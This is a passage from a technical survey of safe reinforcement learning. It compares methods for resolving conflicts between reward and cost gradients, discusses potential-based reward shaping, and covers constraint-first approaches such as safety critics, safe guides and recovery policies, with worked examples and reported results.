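The calculation covers only one small step. A step that lowers the return now may lead to a policy from which later steps gain more, and the gradients at the starting point do not measure this later gain. Constraint-first training relies on such delayed benefits, so a conflict between $g$ and $h$ early in training does not mean that this training will fail.

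In *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026) measured how often reward and cost conflict while an agent explores. Their algorithm, COX-Q, nudges each action in a direction that should raise the return and lower the cost. Where the predicted cost is over the limit, it checks whether the combined direction $g + \lambda h$, with $\lambda$ the current Lagrange multiplier, would lower the return or raise the cost. This happened in fewer than 10 per cent of the first 200,000 steps in five navigation tasks, and in fewer than 2 per cent in a task where the robot pushes an object to a goal.

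These figures do not show that $g$ and $h$ were usually less than 90° apart. In the example above, the two directions always conflict, but the combined direction worsens one of the two objectives only if $\lambda$ is below 0.6 or above about 1.67. COX-Q also compares gradients with respect to the action rather than the network weights. Li and colleagues suggest that conflicts were rare because the obstacles were sparse and most gradients were close to zero. They found that conflicts mattered more for walking robots with speed limits and for simulated driving.

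### Combining gradients that conflict

CRPO, an algorithm that many papers use for comparison, never combines the two gradients. It trains on the main reward alone while the cost is within the limit and on the cost alone while it is over, so the policy can swing back and forth across the limit. Gu, Sel and colleagues (2024), in *Balance Reward and Safety Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, replace this switch with a band around the limit. Above the band, their method, PCRPO, trains only on the cost, and below the band only on the main reward. Inside the band, it measures the angle between $g$ and $h$. If the angle is 90° or less, PCRPO follows the average of the two. If the angle is larger, PCRPO first removes from each gradient the part that opposes the other,

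$$g^+ = g - \frac{g \cdot h}{|h|^2}\,h, \qquad h^+ = h - \frac{g \cdot h}{|g|^2}\,g,$$

and then averages $g^+$ and $h^+$.

In the example, $g^+$ is $(0.64, 0.48)$ and $h^+$ is $(0, 0.8)$, so their average is $(0.32, 0.64)$. A step in this direction raises the main return and lowers the cost, both at a rate of 0.32. The plain average of $g$ and $h$ is $(0.2, 0.4)$, which points in the same direction, so PCRPO only takes a longer step here. Removing the opposing parts makes more difference when one gradient is much longer than the other. If $h$ were ten times as long, at $(-6, 8)$, the plain average would be $(-2.5, 4)$, and following it would lower the main return. PCRPO's average would be $(0.32, 4.24)$, which would still raise it.

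Gu and colleagues justify their rule by saying that its average is longer than the plain one. This is not a strong argument, since a higher learning rate would also lengthen the step. They also prove that each update improves performance if the steps are small and the gradients do not point in exactly opposite directions. However, the proof treats $g + h$ as the gradient of performance, so it only guarantees an improvement in the penalised return with a penalty weight of 1.

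In tests on a simulated walking robot and a humanoid learning to stand up, PCRPO earned more reward than CRPO and had a lower constraint cost. The walker's constraint cost was its motor effort, so that task tested the conflict between speed and energy use, not accident avoidance. On a hopping robot with a speed limit, PCRPO kept to the limit and earned more reward than three other algorithms, two of which broke the limit. On a four-legged robot, it also kept to the limit and earned about as much reward as the others. An older method that removes the opposing part from only one gradient did worse than PCRPO on both reward and cost in the humanoid task.

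In the comparisons with CRPO, however, Gu and colleagues started optimising safety only after 640,000 steps, to encourage exploration. The robots had already practised the task by then, so the results support PCRPO's way of resolving conflicts later in training but provide little evidence about whether lowering the cost helps an agent that is just starting to learn.

A follow-up, *Enhancing Efficiency of Safe Reinforcement Learning via Sample Manipulation* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2024), uses the same angle to decide how many samples to collect before an update. Its method, ESPO, collects more when the gradients conflict, and fewer when they agree or when the agent is training on only one of them. ESPO used between 5.1 and 6.2 million samples on three tasks where CRPO and PCRPO used 8 million, and 7.3 and 7.6 million on two tasks where other algorithms used 10 million, or about 22 to 36 per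 cent fewer. In one comparison, ESPO trained at least partly on the main reward in 99.4 per cent of its steps and CRPO in 35.6 per cent, which suggests that CRPO spent much of its training correcting violations.

Li and colleagues' driving experiments show what can happen when an algorithm does not resolve conflicts between raising reward and lowering cost. They set the cost limit close to zero, so the car was almost always over it and conflicts were frequent. They compared COX-Q with ORAC, which also explores towards higher reward and lower cost but leaves the conflicts unresolved. Both used the same type of critic. The table shows the results of 2,000 test episodes in each scenario, along with collisions and departures from the road during training.

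| Scenario | Algorithm | Test collisions | Test timeouts | Unsafe events in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtaking | ORAC | 97 | 887 | 3,215 |
| Overtaking | COX-Q | 99 | 0 | 1,665 |
| Intersection | ORAC | 18 | 12 | 3,589 |
| Intersection | COX-Q | 12 | 0 | 1,123 |
| T-junction | ORAC | 28 | 86 | 3,837 |
| T-junction | COX-Q | 21 | 5 | 1,794 |

In the overtaking scenario, ORAC's car ran out of time in 44 per cent of episodes. COX-Q's car always finished in time and collided about as often, so ORAC's extra caution did not reduce collisions. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to COX-Q's handling of conflicts. But COX-Q also shortens exploratory steps that would raise the expected cost, which may explain part of the difference. The researchers trained each algorithm only once, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

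*Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) applies the angle rule to agents that learn from a fixed set of recorded data. It notes that the guarantee of steady improvement assumes a convex objective, which neural network policies generally do not have.

Fan and colleagues object that the angle between the gradients does not show how far the policy is from the cost limit. The angle can be the same for a policy whose cost is far below the limit and one that is about to exceed it. Their method, BSPG, splits each update into two parts. The first, $g^+$, raises the main return without changing the cost, at least for small steps. The second moves the cost towards the limit, lowering it when the policy is over the limit and raising it when the policy is under. They tested BSPG on only one task, a navigation task from Safety-Gymnasium, which is a collection of simulated environments for testing safe reinforcement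 learning. BSPG earned more reward than CRPO and ESPO and kept its cost close to the limit, while the other two stayed well below it. Deliberately raising the cost makes sense only if the designer is happy with any cost up to the limit.

### Choosing auxiliary tasks by gradient similarity

Researchers in other parts of machine learning use the same comparison to decide whether an auxiliary task is worth keeping. They calculate the cosine of the angle between the two gradients,

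$$\cos\theta = \frac{g \cdot h}{|g|\,|h|},$$

which is 1 if the gradients point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed. *Unprejudiced Training Auxiliary Tasks Makes Primary Better* (2024) describes a strict version, which leaves an auxiliary task out of training when its cosine with the main task is negative. A softer version, OL-AUX, gradually adjusts the weight of each auxiliary task during training instead.

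In the earlier example, the strict rule would drop the constraint because the cosine between $g$ and $h$ is −0.6. But an agent can't ignore a constraint just because it conflicts with the task. A more suitable test would compare $h$ with the gradient of the penalised return, $g + p\,h$. That cosine is about −0.12 with a penalty of 0.5 and about 0.87 with a penalty of 2, so the same side goal can fail the test or pass it easily, depending on how heavily the designer penalises violations.

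Recent work in reinforcement learning compares gradients mainly to combine goals rather than to select them. *Don't Trade Off Safety*, COX-Q and BSPG all do this, taking the constraint as given. Goldfeder, So and Lipson study selection in image classification and measure the benefit of an auxiliary task directly. In *Generating Auxiliary Tasks with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), they train an agent to invent extra labels for images and reward it according to how well the main network then performs on its original task. With these labels, the network sorted images into 20 categories with 76.2 per cent accuracy, compared with 71.9 per cent without an auxiliary task and 75.5 per cent with extra labels written by people.

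A direct measurement like this can detect benefits that don't appear in the gradients at a single moment. It would be more demanding for a safety goal, because the agent would have to act in its environment, and perhaps fail there, before anyone could measure the gain.

### Longer episodes, denser signals and shared features

If failure ends an episode, an agent that avoids failure has longer to learn the task. Suppose a robot needs 50 steps to reach its goal and has a 2 per cent chance of a fatal collision on each step. It survives long enough in about 36 per cent of episodes, or about 61 per cent if safety training halves the risk per step. But a robot that stands still survives every episode and learns almost nothing about the task, so the extra time helps only if the agent keeps exploring. If episodes continue after a violation, avoiding violations gives the agent no extra time, because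 a careless agent gets just as many steps.

Li and colleagues found that extra steps can even hurt learning. When they let driving episodes continue after a collision or a departure from the road, a car that had left the road could stay there until time ran out. This filled the stored experience with useless examples and severely hindered learning. Ending the episode at once worked better. This supports the idea that useful experience matters more than the number of steps, but it does not directly test whether teaching an agent to survive helps it learn the task.

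A second possible benefit is that costs may arrive more often than rewards, giving the agent more to learn from early on. This is plausible for the robot in the cluttered room, which hits furniture long before it first reaches the goal. In Li and colleagues' navigation tasks, however, costs were rarer than rewards, because the robot earned a small reward whenever it made progress towards the goal but incurred a cost only when it met a hazard. The critics underestimated future costs early in training, and the agents broke the cost limit in training and in tests. Li and colleagues concluded that this error held the agents back more than the way they explored.

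They also tried a denser cost in the driving tasks. Instead of waiting for a collision, they based the cost on measures of risk, such as the time until the car would hit another vehicle. The car learned faster at first but ended up performing worse than with the simple cost. They suggest that each measure captures only some kinds of danger and may have discouraged the car from finding better solutions. When they gave some violations a lower cost than others, the car learned to drive off the road because this had a lower cost than a collision. These observations are brief and have no published figures, so they are weaker evidence than the main experiments.

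Finally, features learned for predicting danger may also be useful for the task. To predict collisions, a network has to represent where obstacles are and how fast the robot is moving, and a policy for reaching the goal needs the same information. Jaderberg and colleagues' video game and maze experiments support this kind of sharing for other auxiliary goals. Li and colleagues' driving agent shared layers between its reward and cost critics, but they did not compare it with an agent that had separate critics, so their results do not show whether sharing helped. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that auxiliary tasks can provide a learning signal when rewards are sparse, but that no theory guarantees that they help with the main goal.

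### When an extra reward changes the best policy

A designer who wants the agent to learn safety alongside the task might add a small reward for every step without a collision. This can change which policy is best. Suppose the robot earns 1 for reaching its goal, which ends the episode, and can get there safely in 50 steps. With a discount of 0.99, this is worth about 0.61, compared with 0 for standing still. If the robot also earns 0.02 for each safe step, reaching the goal is worth about $0.61 + 0.79 = 1.40$, but standing still forever is worth $0.02/(1 - 0.99) = 2$. In this example, any bonus above 0.01 per step makes standing still the best policy.

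Course slides from Brown University (2024) describe an agent that has to ride a bicycle to a goal and also earns a reward for balancing. If turning towards the goal risks a fall, the best policy may be to ride in circles.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to add a reward without this side effect. The designer chooses a potential $\Phi(s)$, a number for each state that expresses how promising it is. When the agent moves from state $s$ to state $s'$, it receives the extra reward

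$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

This is potential-based shaping. It leaves the best policy unchanged because nearly all the extra rewards cancel when added up over an episode:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t F(s_t, s_{t+1}) = \gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

If the task continues forever and $\Phi$ is bounded, the first term on the right shrinks to zero. If the task ends, the designer can set $\Phi$ to zero in every final state. Either way, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ is left. It depends only on the agent's starting state, so it shifts the return of every policy by the same amount.

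The potential could be the robot's distance from the nearest obstacle in metres. If the robot moves from a spot with 1 metre of clearance to one with 0.2 metres, it receives $0.99 \times 0.2 - 1 = -0.802$. If it then moves back, it receives $0.99 \times 1 - 0.2 = 0.79$. The discounted total for the round trip is $-0.0199$, the same as it would have received for standing still at 1 metre for two steps. The robot gets an immediate signal when it approaches or leaves an obstacle, but it cannot gain from going back and forth or from keeping its distance indefinitely.

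*Policy invariance under reward transformations* also shows that this form is necessary in general. Any other added reward, apart from a positive rescaling of the original, may lead the agent to a worse policy unless the designer knows more about the environment.

For the same reason, potential-based shaping cannot enforce a constraint. If the quickest route to the goal scrapes a chair and the main reward ignores collisions, that route is still the best policy after shaping. A collision penalty is useful only if it changes which policy is best. A designer can therefore use a safety potential to speed up learning, but still needs a penalty or a cost limit to make the final policy safe.

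Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several learning algorithms, shaping has the same effect as adding the potential to the agent's initial value estimates. Given the same experience, an agent with shaping and an agent initialized this way make the same updates. A safety potential therefore acts as a first guess about which states are worth visiting, and the agent revises this guess as it learns. A safety critic trained beforehand could supply the potential, which would be low wherever the critic predicts a high cost.

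Designers can also keep the side goal out of the reward. An agent can learn useful features by predicting collisions in a separate part of its network, while its policy still maximises the original reward. The prediction task may interfere with the main task in the layers they share, but it does not change which policy is best.

Removing the side goal later has a similar effect. A reward curriculum, which changes the reward in stages, could give the robot 0.02 per safe step at first and then stop. Without the bonus, standing still is worth 0 and reaching the goal is worth 0.61, so the early bonus affects where the agent starts its search but not which policy is best. If the robot has learned to stand still and has stopped exploring, it may never find out that the goal is now worth more. The designer also has to keep a penalty or a limit on constraint violations when the bonus ends, because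 otherwise the robot may lose its safe habits as it learns the task.

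## Learning safety first and the task second

Constraint-first methods keep a component from the safety phase in use during the task phase to prevent the agent from losing its safe habits. Depending on the method, this component is a safety critic that rejects risky actions, a cautious policy that acts as a teacher, or a recovery policy that takes over near danger.

### A safety critic from an easier task

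Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, proposed SQRL, short for "safety Q-functions for reinforcement learning". The agent practises in an environment where failures are acceptable, then learns a new task where they are not. Its only safety information is a label $I(s)$, which is 1 if the state is a failure, such as a fallen robot or a dropped object, and 0 otherwise. Failure ends the episode. The designer does not have to specify which other states are risky, because the safety critic learns this from the labels:

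$$Q_{\text{safe}}(s,a) = I(s) + \big(1 - I(s)\big)\,\gamma_{\text{safe}}\,\mathbb{E}\left[Q_{\text{safe}}(s',a')\right].$$

If $s$ is a failure, the value is 1. Otherwise it is the discounted average value of the next state $s'$ and the action $a'$ that the policy takes there. Training therefore raises the values of the actions that led to a failure, working backwards one step at a time. The agent rejects any action whose value is above a threshold $\epsilon$.

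With a safety discount of 0.9, an action that makes failure certain in exactly $k$ steps has a value of $0.9^k$. This is 0.206 for 15 steps and 0.185 for 16, so a critic with a threshold of 0.2 flags certain failure up to 15 steps ahead. If the failure has only a 50 per cent chance of happening, the value is half as large, and the critic flags it at most eight steps ahead. Because the value also depends on the delay, a threshold of 0.2 is not the same as a 20 per cent chance of failure.

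The critic has to flag a collision early enough for the agent to avoid it. The wheeled robot from the earlier example drives at 2 metres per second and needs 2 metres to stop. Suppose it chooses ten actions per second and its policy would drive it straight into the wall. With the settings above, the critic flags the collision 3 metres from the wall, which is early enough. With Srinivasan and colleagues' default discount of 0.7 and threshold of 0.1, the critic flags it only six steps ahead, or 1.2 metres from the wall. By then the robot has left the viability kernel and can no longer avoid the collision.

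The critic's values also depend on which policy it assumes the agent will follow. Suppose a careful step takes the agent to a square beside a lava pit, where a random policy would fall in on the next move 30 per cent of the time. Under that policy, the careful step has a value of at least $0.9^2 \times 0.3 = 0.243$, so the agent rejects it. An agent that avoids flagged actions would not fall in, and for this agent the same step might have a value of zero. A critic that learns from all the experience gathered since the start of training, including the early random behaviour, is therefore too pessimistic. Srinivasan and colleagues train it on the behaviour of a policy that the critic itself restricts:

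$$\bar\pi(a \mid s) \propto \begin{cases} \pi(a \mid s) & \text{if } Q_{\text{safe}}(s,a) \le \epsilon,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

This rule is called masking. To apply it, the agent samples several actions, discards those with predicted risk above the threshold and chooses among the rest. If none is left, it takes the sampled action with the lowest predicted risk. During practice it prefers actions just below the threshold, so that the critic learns the boundary between safe and unsafe actions.

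The implementation only partly follows this idea. The restricted policy collects the critic's training data, but the next action $a'$ in the critic's equation comes from the unrestricted policy. Srinivasan and colleagues made this change because an untrained critic predicts that most actions will fail and would reject the safe ones too. In simulations of a four-legged robot called Minitaur, they also compared critics trained with and without fresh experience from the latest policy. With fresh experience, the robot fell less often during practice and earned a significantly higher reward on the later task.

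The agent keeps both the critic and its practice policy in the task phase. It trains on the new main reward while the critic continues to mask its actions, and a Lagrange multiplier pushes the policy towards actions the critic rates as safe. The practice phase also has a main reward, for an easier version of the task, so SQRL is not purely constraint-first. For example, the Minitaur robot learns to walk while its critic learns which actions make it fall.

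Srinivasan and colleagues prove that every policy in the task phase keeps its discounted probability of failure below the threshold, but only under strong assumptions. The critic must be exact, and its practice data must cover every state and action that comes up later. Any action that can lead directly to failure must do so with a probability above the threshold. Without this last condition, small risks could add up unnoticed. A robot with a 1 per cent chance of falling on every step falls in about 99 per cent of 500-step episodes, but with a discount of 0.7 its critic value is only about 0.023, well below a threshold of 0.1.

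The proof also needs a safe action to exist in every safe state. As written, the assumption only requires that some action can lead to another state that is not itself a failure. A robot 1.5 metres from the wall and moving towards it at 2 metres per second meets this requirement, although it will crash whatever it does. The experiments do not rely on these assumptions and probably violate the coverage assumption, since the new tasks require speeds and movements that the agent did not practise.

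### How SQRL performed on new tasks

Srinivasan and colleagues tested SQRL in three simulated environments. In the first, an agent with noisy movements could cross a narrow bridge between two lava pits or take a longer route around them. In the second, Minitaur practised walking at 0.3 metres per second and then had to walk at 0.4. In the third, a robot hand with 24 joints practised rotating a cube by a quarter turn and then had to rotate it one and a half times as far without dropping it.

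The experiments compared SQRL with soft actor-critic (SAC) without a safety critic and with four other methods that take risk into account, including CPO. All the methods had the same practice and task phases, so differences in the results come from how each method handles safety, not from extra training.

On the bridge task, every method eventually performed well, but only SQRL was safe during training, failing about 1 per cent of the time. The Minitaur robot fell about 5 per cent of the time with SQRL and about three times as often with plain SAC. SQRL also learned faster and more steadily, because SAC's reward dropped sharply whenever it tried a policy that made the robot fall. On the cube task, SQRL dropped the cube least often, but SAC ended with better performance. Srinivasan and colleagues concluded that the safety critic had made the agent too cautious, even though the new task was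 only a harder version of the one it had practised.

The designer can partly control this caution by changing the threshold. On the bridge task, an agent with a threshold of 0.05 took the long way round, and one with a threshold of 0.2 went between the pits. Raising the threshold also makes the critic flag failure later. With the discount of 0.65 listed for this environment, it would flag certain failure six steps ahead at a threshold of 0.05 but only three steps ahead at 0.2.

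### A guide that never sees the task reward

In *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration*, Yang, Simão and colleagues (2023) introduced SaGui, a method that first trains a "safe guide" in a controlled environment that has safety costs but no goal. A second policy, the student, then learns the task in the real environment with the guide's help. The designer can train the guide before choosing a task and reuse it for many tasks.

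A guide with no reward at all could simply stand still. Yang and colleagues tried giving it only an entropy bonus for random behaviour, and the resulting guide was safe but explored a small area. They therefore added a novelty reward equal to the expected distance between the current state and the next one:

$$r_{\text{novelty}}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\delta(s, s')\right].$$

In their experiments, $\delta$ is how far the robot moves in one step. Standing still earns nothing, so the inactive safe policy is no longer one of the best. The reward is the same for new places and old ones, so a robot driving in circles earns as much as one crossing the room. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the reward doesn't explicitly promote exploration, but they found that longer steps combined with random behaviour took the guide much further in practice. A Lagrangian version of SAC trains the guide to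 maximise this reward while keeping its cost under the limit.

Yang and colleagues prove that a policy that is safe in the practice environment stays safe in the real one under certain conditions. Both environments must have the same actions, and the practice cost limit must be no higher than the real one. The guide can also ignore part of what the robot senses in the real environment, such as the direction of the goal. If $\Xi(s)$ is the part of state $s$ that the guide receives, then

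$$\Xi(s) = \Xi(s') \;\Rightarrow\; Q^c_\pi(s,a) = Q^c_\pi(s',a),$$

where $Q^c_\pi$ is the expected future cost. Two states that look the same to the guide must therefore be equally dangerous. This holds if the only difference is the position of a goal that does not affect collisions. If the real task involves carrying a heavy load that lengthens the robot's stopping distance, and the guide cannot sense the load, the condition fails.

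The condition is stated for every policy in the real task, but the proof only needs it for policies that ignore the goal, as the guide does. A policy that heads for the goal may drive through a hazard when the goal is on one side and avoid it when the goal is on the other, so its future cost depends on the goal. The theorem therefore covers the guide but not the student.

### Teaching the student and choosing who acts

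The student learns from the main reward plus a bonus for choosing actions that the guide considers likely:

$$r'' = r + \beta \log \pi_{\text{guide}}(a \mid \Xi(s)).$$

If the guide would steer away from a chair with probability 0.5 and drive at it with probability 0.01, the bonuses are about $-0.7\beta$ and $-4.6\beta$, so steering away is better by $3.9\beta$. The weight $\beta$ is the student's Lagrange multiplier, so the student imitates the guide closely while the student is over the cost limit and then concentrates on the task. When Yang and colleagues instead kept the weight fixed or lowered it on a schedule, safety was no different but learning was slower.

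They also compared two rules for deciding which policy acts. With the "control-switch" rule, the student starts every episode, and the guide takes over for the rest of the episode after the first unsafe step. With the "linear-decay" rule, the probability that the guide acts falls at a constant rate over training. Because the control-switch rule reacts only after a violation, it cannot enforce a ban on unsafe steps, but it suits a limit that permits some cost. Its advantage is that the student collects more of its own experience. When the student trains on the guide's experience, SaGui reweights each example by how likely the student would have been to take the same action.

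Yang and colleagues tested SaGui on three navigation tasks built with Safety Gym. The easiest has one fixed hazard and a cost limit of 5. The second has a car-like robot, four hazards, four vases and a cost limit of 8. The hardest has a cost limit of 25, and its eight hazards, one vase and goal move to random positions before each episode. Episodes last up to 1,000 steps, and each result comes from ten training runs.

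Two comparison methods that learned from scratch, CPO and Lagrangian SAC, broke the limit early in training on the two easier tasks and never became safe on the hardest. Another method, EGPO, had help from an expert policy already trained on the target task. Only EGPO and SaGui with control-switch stayed within the limit throughout training, and SaGui soon matched EGPO's performance without such an expert. When the student had to act alone, only SaGui with control-switch produced a safe, high-performing policy on all three tasks. The linear-decay version did worse, probably because it had too little of the student's own experience early in training.

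In ablations on the easiest task, a student that always acted for itself reached a similar final policy but broke the limit early in training. When only the guide acted, training was safe, but the student did not learn a safe, high-performing policy. Students also needed fewer interactions to learn the task if their guide had trained with the novelty reward. This last result is some of the more direct evidence that practice without the main reward can speed up learning the task, if the agent practises moving safely and not just avoiding costs.

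### Why pretrained weights can hold the agent back

A simpler way to transfer safety is to train one network on the cost and a substitute reward, then continue training it on the task. Yang and colleagues tried this with CPO and Lagrangian SAC. It did not obviously improve on learning from scratch, except for CPO on the easiest task, and it sometimes made the final policy worse.

*Towards Fast Safe Online Reinforcement Learning via Policy Finetuning* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2024) studied a related case, in which agents first learn about both the reward and the cost from recorded data, then continue learning in a simulated environment. Continuing directly from the pretrained networks is called a warm start. In the BallCircle task, with a cost limit of 20, the pretrained policy had a reward of 166 and a cost of 11. The table shows what happened over 500 further updates, each with three episodes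 of new experience.

| Method | Reward at 100 updates | Cost at 100 | Reward at 500 updates | Cost at 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 170.8 | 88.9 | 241.7 | 10.9 |
| Warm start | 54.7 | 0.0 | 176.6 | 18.5 |
| Marvel | 580.3 | 19.2 | 603.9 | 19.8 |

After 100 updates, the warm start had lost two thirds of its original reward and had a cost of zero, partly because of its cost critic. Training on recorded data usually adds a penalty to unfamiliar actions, because the agent cannot test them, and most of the recorded actions had no cost. The critic therefore assigned almost no cost to familiar actions and a high cost to unfamiliar ones, so the agent kept to familiar actions.

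Marvel, the method Chen and colleagues propose, retrains both critics on the same recorded data without this penalty before the agent acts in the environment. It also adjusts the Lagrange multiplier faster than usual. To check the critics, they measured the correlation between the rankings of actions by predicted cost and by true cost, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. For recorded states in BallCircle, this correlation rose from 0.17 to 0.83. The pretrained critics were worth keeping despite their errors. When Marvel started with new critics instead, it ended with a reward of 1.2 and a cost of 51.

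A warm start is not reliably safe either. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, a warm-started agent had a cost of 180.5 after a fifth of the training, again with a limit of 20. On another task, BallRun, learning from scratch reached a slightly higher final reward than Marvel at almost the same cost. The agents also learned about the task from the recorded data, so these experiments do not isolate the effect of safety pretraining. But they show how a cost critic can be useful and still slow the agent down if its errors favour familiar behaviour.

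### A recovery policy that opposes the task

*Learning to Recover for Safe Reinforcement Learning* calls its method TU-Recovery, where TU stands for "task-unaware". The method trains a safety critic, then a recovery policy, and only then a task policy.

In TU-Recovery, a random policy first explores the environment while a critic learns to predict the policy's future constraint violations, using essentially the same equation as SQRL. The recovery policy then learns to minimise the critic's values, receiving $-Q(s,a)$ as its reward on every step. During task training, the task policy proposes an action, and the recovery policy replaces it if the critic's value is above a threshold. Recovery RL, an earlier method, switches between policies in the same way, but TU-Recovery finishes training the recovery policy before task training begins and never trains it on the main reward.

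A critic for a random policy worked better here than the alternatives, although Srinivasan and colleagues wanted to avoid such a critic. With a critic learned from the recovery policy's own behaviour, the agent earned less reward and had more violations in task training. Using the distance to the nearest obstacle as a hand-made measure of risk gave results between those of the two critics. Unlike the recovery policy's critic, the random policy's critic predicted risk that fell evenly with distance from an obstacle in every direction. One possible reason is that a competent recovery policy rarely hits anything, so its critic has few failures to learn from. A pessimistic critic may also do less harm when a recovery policy can lead the robot away from danger than when the critic can only reject actions.

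But the takeover can trap the agent. Suppose an obstacle stands directly between the robot and its goal, and the critic triggers recovery at a distance of half a metre. The task policy drives the robot forward to that distance, the recovery policy moves it back, and the cycle repeats without the robot reaching the goal. The researchers found that this could happen even after both policies had finished training. If the obstacle is behind the robot, both policies move the robot away from it, and recovery speeds up the task.

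To prevent this, TU-Recovery adds an auxiliary reward that teaches the task policy to recover by itself:

$$b(s,a) = \alpha\, f\big(Q(s,a)\big)\,\langle a, a_{\text{rec}}\rangle.$$

The function $f$ rises smoothly from about 0 where the predicted risk is low to about 1 where it is high, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the reward. The last factor is the dot product between the task action and the recovery action. If both are movements of length 1 and the recovery action is to back away, then driving at the obstacle gives $-1$, moving sideways gives 0 and backing away gives $+1$. Near the obstacle, the task policy is therefore penalized for driving straight at it but not for moving sideways to get around it. Far from danger, $f$ is close to 0, so the main reward is almost unchanged.

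The auxiliary reward may change which policy is best because it is not potential-based shaping. The paper proves that, with a sharp threshold and a very large $\alpha$, the action with the highest immediate reward is the recovery action in risky states and the best task action elsewhere. The proof covers only immediate reward, so the auxiliary reward could still make the agent avoid risky areas it should cross.

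The researchers tested the method in a Safety Gym room with obstacles and random start and goal positions. After training, they switched off the recovery policy to find out what the task policies had learned, and averaged the results over ten runs.

| How the task policy trained | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Without constraints | 22.1 | 15.8 |
| TU-Recovery | 23.7 | 8.0 |
| TU-Recovery with auxiliary reward, sigmoid $f$ | 22.2 | 4.3 |
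| TU-Recovery with auxiliary reward, Gaussian $f$ | 22.6 | 5.8 |

The policy that trained with a recovery policy had about half the cost of the unconstrained one and earned 7 per cent more reward, even when tested without the recovery policy. This is what we would expect if learning safety first also helps with the task, but a 7 per cent difference in one environment is weak evidence. Adding the auxiliary reward cut the cost by a further 46 per cent with the sigmoid version and 28 per cent with the Gaussian version, but the policies earned about 5 or 6 per cent less reward.

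The auxiliary reward helped much less while the recovery policy was still active. Over task training, the average reward per unit of cost was 1.32 without constraints, 2.56 with TU-Recovery and about 2.67 with either auxiliary reward. The auxiliary reward is therefore mainly useful if the designer wants to remove the recovery policy later. It could not replace the recovery policy during training, because an agent with only the auxiliary reward became safer gradually and had more violations along the way. The main comparison includes no other safe reinforcement learning method, so the results do not show whether TU-Recovery is better than a Lagrangian method or SQRL.

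### The failures in the practice phase

All three methods shift failures into the practice phase, but none of the three papers compares total violations across all phases with the total for an agent that learned only the task.

Srinivasan and colleagues come closest to showing whether practising reduces failures overall. They plot failure rates during practice, and SQRL failed less often during it than the methods they compared it with. But all of those methods practised too, so the experiments include no agent that skipped practice. Yang and colleagues compare SaGui with agents that learned from scratch, but they leave the guide's training out of the evaluation. *Learning to Recover for Safe Reinforcement Learning* reports costs only for task training and testing, so it omits violations by the random policy and by the recovery policy as it learned.

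Minitaur practised for 500,000 steps, as many as it then spent on the new task, and the robot hand practised for a million steps, twice as many as it spent on the new task. If Minitaur's fall rates refer to episodes, and each phase has about 1,000 episodes of 500 steps, then SQRL fell about 50 times on the new task and SAC about 150 times. If, for illustration, practice had caused 300 falls and an agent without practice would have fallen as often as SAC, then SQRL would avoid 100 falls per task and make up for the falls in practice after three tasks. In general, if practice causes $F$ failures and prevents $S$ failures on each later task, it takes $F/S$ tasks to prevent as many failures as it caused.

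Yang and colleagues make the same argument for SaGui. One guide can help many students, so each task requires less guide training as the number of tasks grows. This favours training the guide without a task reward, because a guide that has learned one task may be less useful for the next. The benefit depends on the new tasks having the same dangers, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the guide may not help if the cost function changes.

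A simple count also gives every failure equal weight. Srinivasan and colleagues suggest practising in a simulator, with a slow-moving robot or with a person present, or learning from records of past accidents. Constraint-first training therefore suits developers who have a realistic simulator, cheap and sturdy hardware, or a large collection of recorded failures. It is a poor choice for someone with one expensive robot, no simulator and only one task to learn, since the practice failures would happen on that robot.

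Recorded failures can make the method practical on real machines. In *Failure-Aware RL*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) trained a robot arm to push fragile objects, push objects past a moving obstacle, and play a form of football within a marked area. They started from demonstrations of the task, of failures, and of escapes from near-failure. Their method, FARL, uses these to learn a task policy, a recovery policy, and a model that predicts violations over the next few steps. The model and the recovery policy then stay fixed while the task policy improves on the real arm. FARL reduced failures that needed human intervention by 73.1 per cent on average, and raised task performance by 11.3 per cent. People still have to provide examples of failure, but they can choose which failures to record and how many.

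Li and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason for the better performance. If the task policy proposes risky actions with probability $p$, safe actions are better for the task by $\delta$ on average, and recovery fails with probability $\epsilon_{\text{rec}}$, then replacing risky actions improves learning by at least about $p\,\delta\,(1-\epsilon_{\text{rec}})$, minus a term that shrinks with $\epsilon_{\text{rec}}$. With $p = 0.2$, $\delta = 0.5$ and $\epsilon_{\text{rec}} = 0.1$, the first term is 0.09. But the theorem assumes that $\delta$ is positive, meaning that safe actions are also better for the task. That is plausible when a failure ruins the attempt, as when the arm pushes an object out of reach, but less plausible when the fastest route passes close to danger.

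### Guarantees from a policy that is already safe

FARL reduces failures but does not guarantee a limit on them. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) proves that a method called SOOPER keeps the expected cost within the limit in every episode with high probability, while the agent's performance approaches that of the best safe policy. SOOPER needs a prior policy, a cautious one that already satisfies the constraint but may perform the task poorly. The designer can train this policy in a simulator or from recorded data.

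SOOPER also learns a model of the environment that estimates its own uncertainty. With this model it predicts the cost of following the prior policy and, like CAP, adds a margin for the model's uncertainty. Let $\hat Q_c(s_t,a_t)$ be this pessimistic estimate if the agent takes action $a_t$ and then hands control to the prior policy. The agent may take the action only if

$$c_{<t} + \gamma^t \hat Q_c(s_t, a_t) < d,$$

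where $c_{<t}$ is the discounted cost so far in the episode and $d$ is the limit. Otherwise the prior policy acts. For example, suppose the limit is 5 and the agent has already incurred a cost of 3. It may take an action that would add at most 1.5, but if its preferred action could add 2.5, the prior policy takes over. Early in the episode, with no cost so far, it could have taken either. The agent only takes an action if it can still finish the episode within the limit by handing over afterwards, which is why the rule keeps it safe.

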